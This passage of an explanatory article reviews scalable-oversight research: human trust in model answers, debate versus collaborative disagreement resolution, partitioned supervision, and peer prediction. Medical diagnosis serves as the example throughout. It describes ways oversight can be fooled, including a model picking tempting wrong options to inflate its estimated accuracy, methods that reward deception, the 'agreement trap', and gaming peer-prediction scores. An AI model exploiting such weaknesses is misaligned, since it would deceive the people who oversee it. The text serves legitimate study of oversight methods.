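In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with the model. Their final accuracy was 71%, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's first answer. Half of them had read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement over their own first guesses was not significantly larger. The two-sided arguments did seem to help on questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters most.

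In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Those who received AI-written suggestions about what to check scored 73%, and those who saw only the model's answer scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims made people trust its conclusion. A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

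Experts may have the same bias when they review a model's work. It may have affected the doctors who read an LLM judge's comments before checking chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis. Developers could ask doctors to record their own answers before showing them the model's.

Because a judge can be accurate just by trusting a good model, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring how much an oversight method rewards honesty. Suppose a judge gives an answer a probability of 80% when a model argues for it truthfully, and gives the false answer 60% when a model argues for that instead. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is

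ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29

A positive number means that a model would gain by telling the truth, but researchers have to know which answer is true before they can calculate the number. If the 80% was for "serrated" and the 60% was for "hyperplastic", the result is positive for the gastroenterologist who believes the answer is "serrated". It is −0.29 for the one who believes the answer is "hyperplastic", which would mean that the method rewards deception.

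### Models that resolve their disagreements

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with a joint search for the answer. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the claim or step on which their dispute depends. In each round, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then gives the final verdict.

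For the polyp, the crux might be whether its edge is blurred, which a doctor could check more easily than the whole diagnosis. But if the models differ only in how they weigh a missed lesion against an unnecessary removal, looking at the image again will not help.

The researchers tested the method on 620 difficult questions, mostly in science, for which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judge's average accuracy was 62.1% with this method, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from each model. However, always choosing the stronger model's answer would have been 64.6% accurate.

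The judge also made few independent decisions. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in one set of tests the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of all discussions in those tests ended with both models agreeing on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap. With a stronger judge, debate worked slightly better than this method.

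The method relies on one of the starting answers being right and on the models making different mistakes. If both models start with the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to discuss. If experts disagree because the evidence is inconclusive, agreement between two models on a diagnosis may only hide the uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues count an unresolved dispute as a kind of collapse, but for some medical images an unresolved dispute would be the most accurate result.

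### Ruling answers out

Specialists who cannot identify a patient's disease may still be able to rule some diseases out. A heart specialist, for example, might be sure that a patient's symptoms do not come from the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such answers.

Suppose each question has K options, with one specialist for each. For each question, researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" provides the full answer. A "no" rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, each with equal probability. When the model gives a wrong answer, it therefore has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. It follows that

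accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers that the specialists ruled out

If there are five options and the model chooses a ruled-out option 6% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 76%.

Each "no" contains less information than a full answer, so researchers need more of them. To match the precision of n full answers, they need n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy) "no" answers, which is about five times as many in this example.

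The accuracy estimate is reliable only if the option is chosen at random. Suppose that whenever the model is wrong, it picks the most tempting wrong diagnosis, and the specialists rule out only absurd diagnoses. The model will never choose a ruled-out option, so its estimated accuracy will be 100% instead of 76%.

The specialists also have to be right when they rule out an option, because the formula multiplies their mistakes. If 2% of their "no" answers reject the correct option, a model that is right 76% of the time will choose a ruled-out option in 7.4% of cases (0.98 × 6% + 0.02 × 76%), and its estimated accuracy will fall to 70.4%. Collecting more answers does not remove this error, even if the specialists err independently.

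Yin and colleagues used answers they already had, instead of asking specialists, to work out which options to rule out. For medical abstracts sorted by disease, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% they got from full answers. This is good evidence that the formula works, but it does not show how often real specialists would be right.

Ruling answers out could help with some disputes. Dermatologists who disagree about whether a photograph shows melanoma or a haemangioma could all rule out eczema. But because the options are chosen at random, they would sometimes be asked whether it shows melanoma, which is what they disagree about. If they skipped those questions, the options they ruled out would no longer be random. The flat, pale polyp has only two likely diagnoses, so ruling out one is the same as choosing the other. The paper acknowledges that its method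 cannot define reliable labels when the truth is ambiguous.

### Rewarding informative reports

Peer prediction rewards people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 to encourage honest feedback when nobody can check the truth.

Suppose that in earlier honest readings, when reader A called a polyp serrated, reader B did so 70% of the time. When A called it hyperplastic, B called it serrated 20% of the time. Researchers can treat A's report on a new polyp as a forecast of B's report and penalise it using the Brier score:

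| What A believes | A's expected penalty for reporting "serrated" | A's expected penalty for reporting "hyperplastic" |
|---|---|---|
| The polyp is serrated | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| The polyp is hyperplastic | 0.41 | 0.16 |

For example, if A believes the polyp is serrated, an honest report forecasts a 70% chance that B will agree, and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. In both rows, A does better by being honest, provided that B is honest too.

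The readers could also cheat by calling every polyp hyperplastic without looking. Each report would then count as a forecast of a 20% chance that the other reader answers "serrated". The other reader would never give that answer, so the penalty would be only 0.2² = 0.04. Later versions of the method discourage this by subtracting the agreement two readers would reach on unrelated cases, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement.

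*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The researchers scored answers from three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, using Mistral-7B, which is about the size of the smallest Llama model, as the expert. Across 85 subject areas, the larger Llama models received higher average scores, and higher scores tended to go with greater accuracy. Peer prediction can therefore help identify better models without an answer key, but the researchers still needed known answers to measure accuracy and confirm that the scores were useful.

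Unlike debate, peer prediction can give a score even when no answer is correct, because it compares reports only with other reports. For the same reason, a high score does not show that a report is true. The method works best when two readers' reports are linked only by the case itself. If both readers learned the same bad habit, their shared mistakes help them predict each other and raise their scores. A radiologist who correctly sees a nodule that everyone else misses would get a better score by not reporting it.
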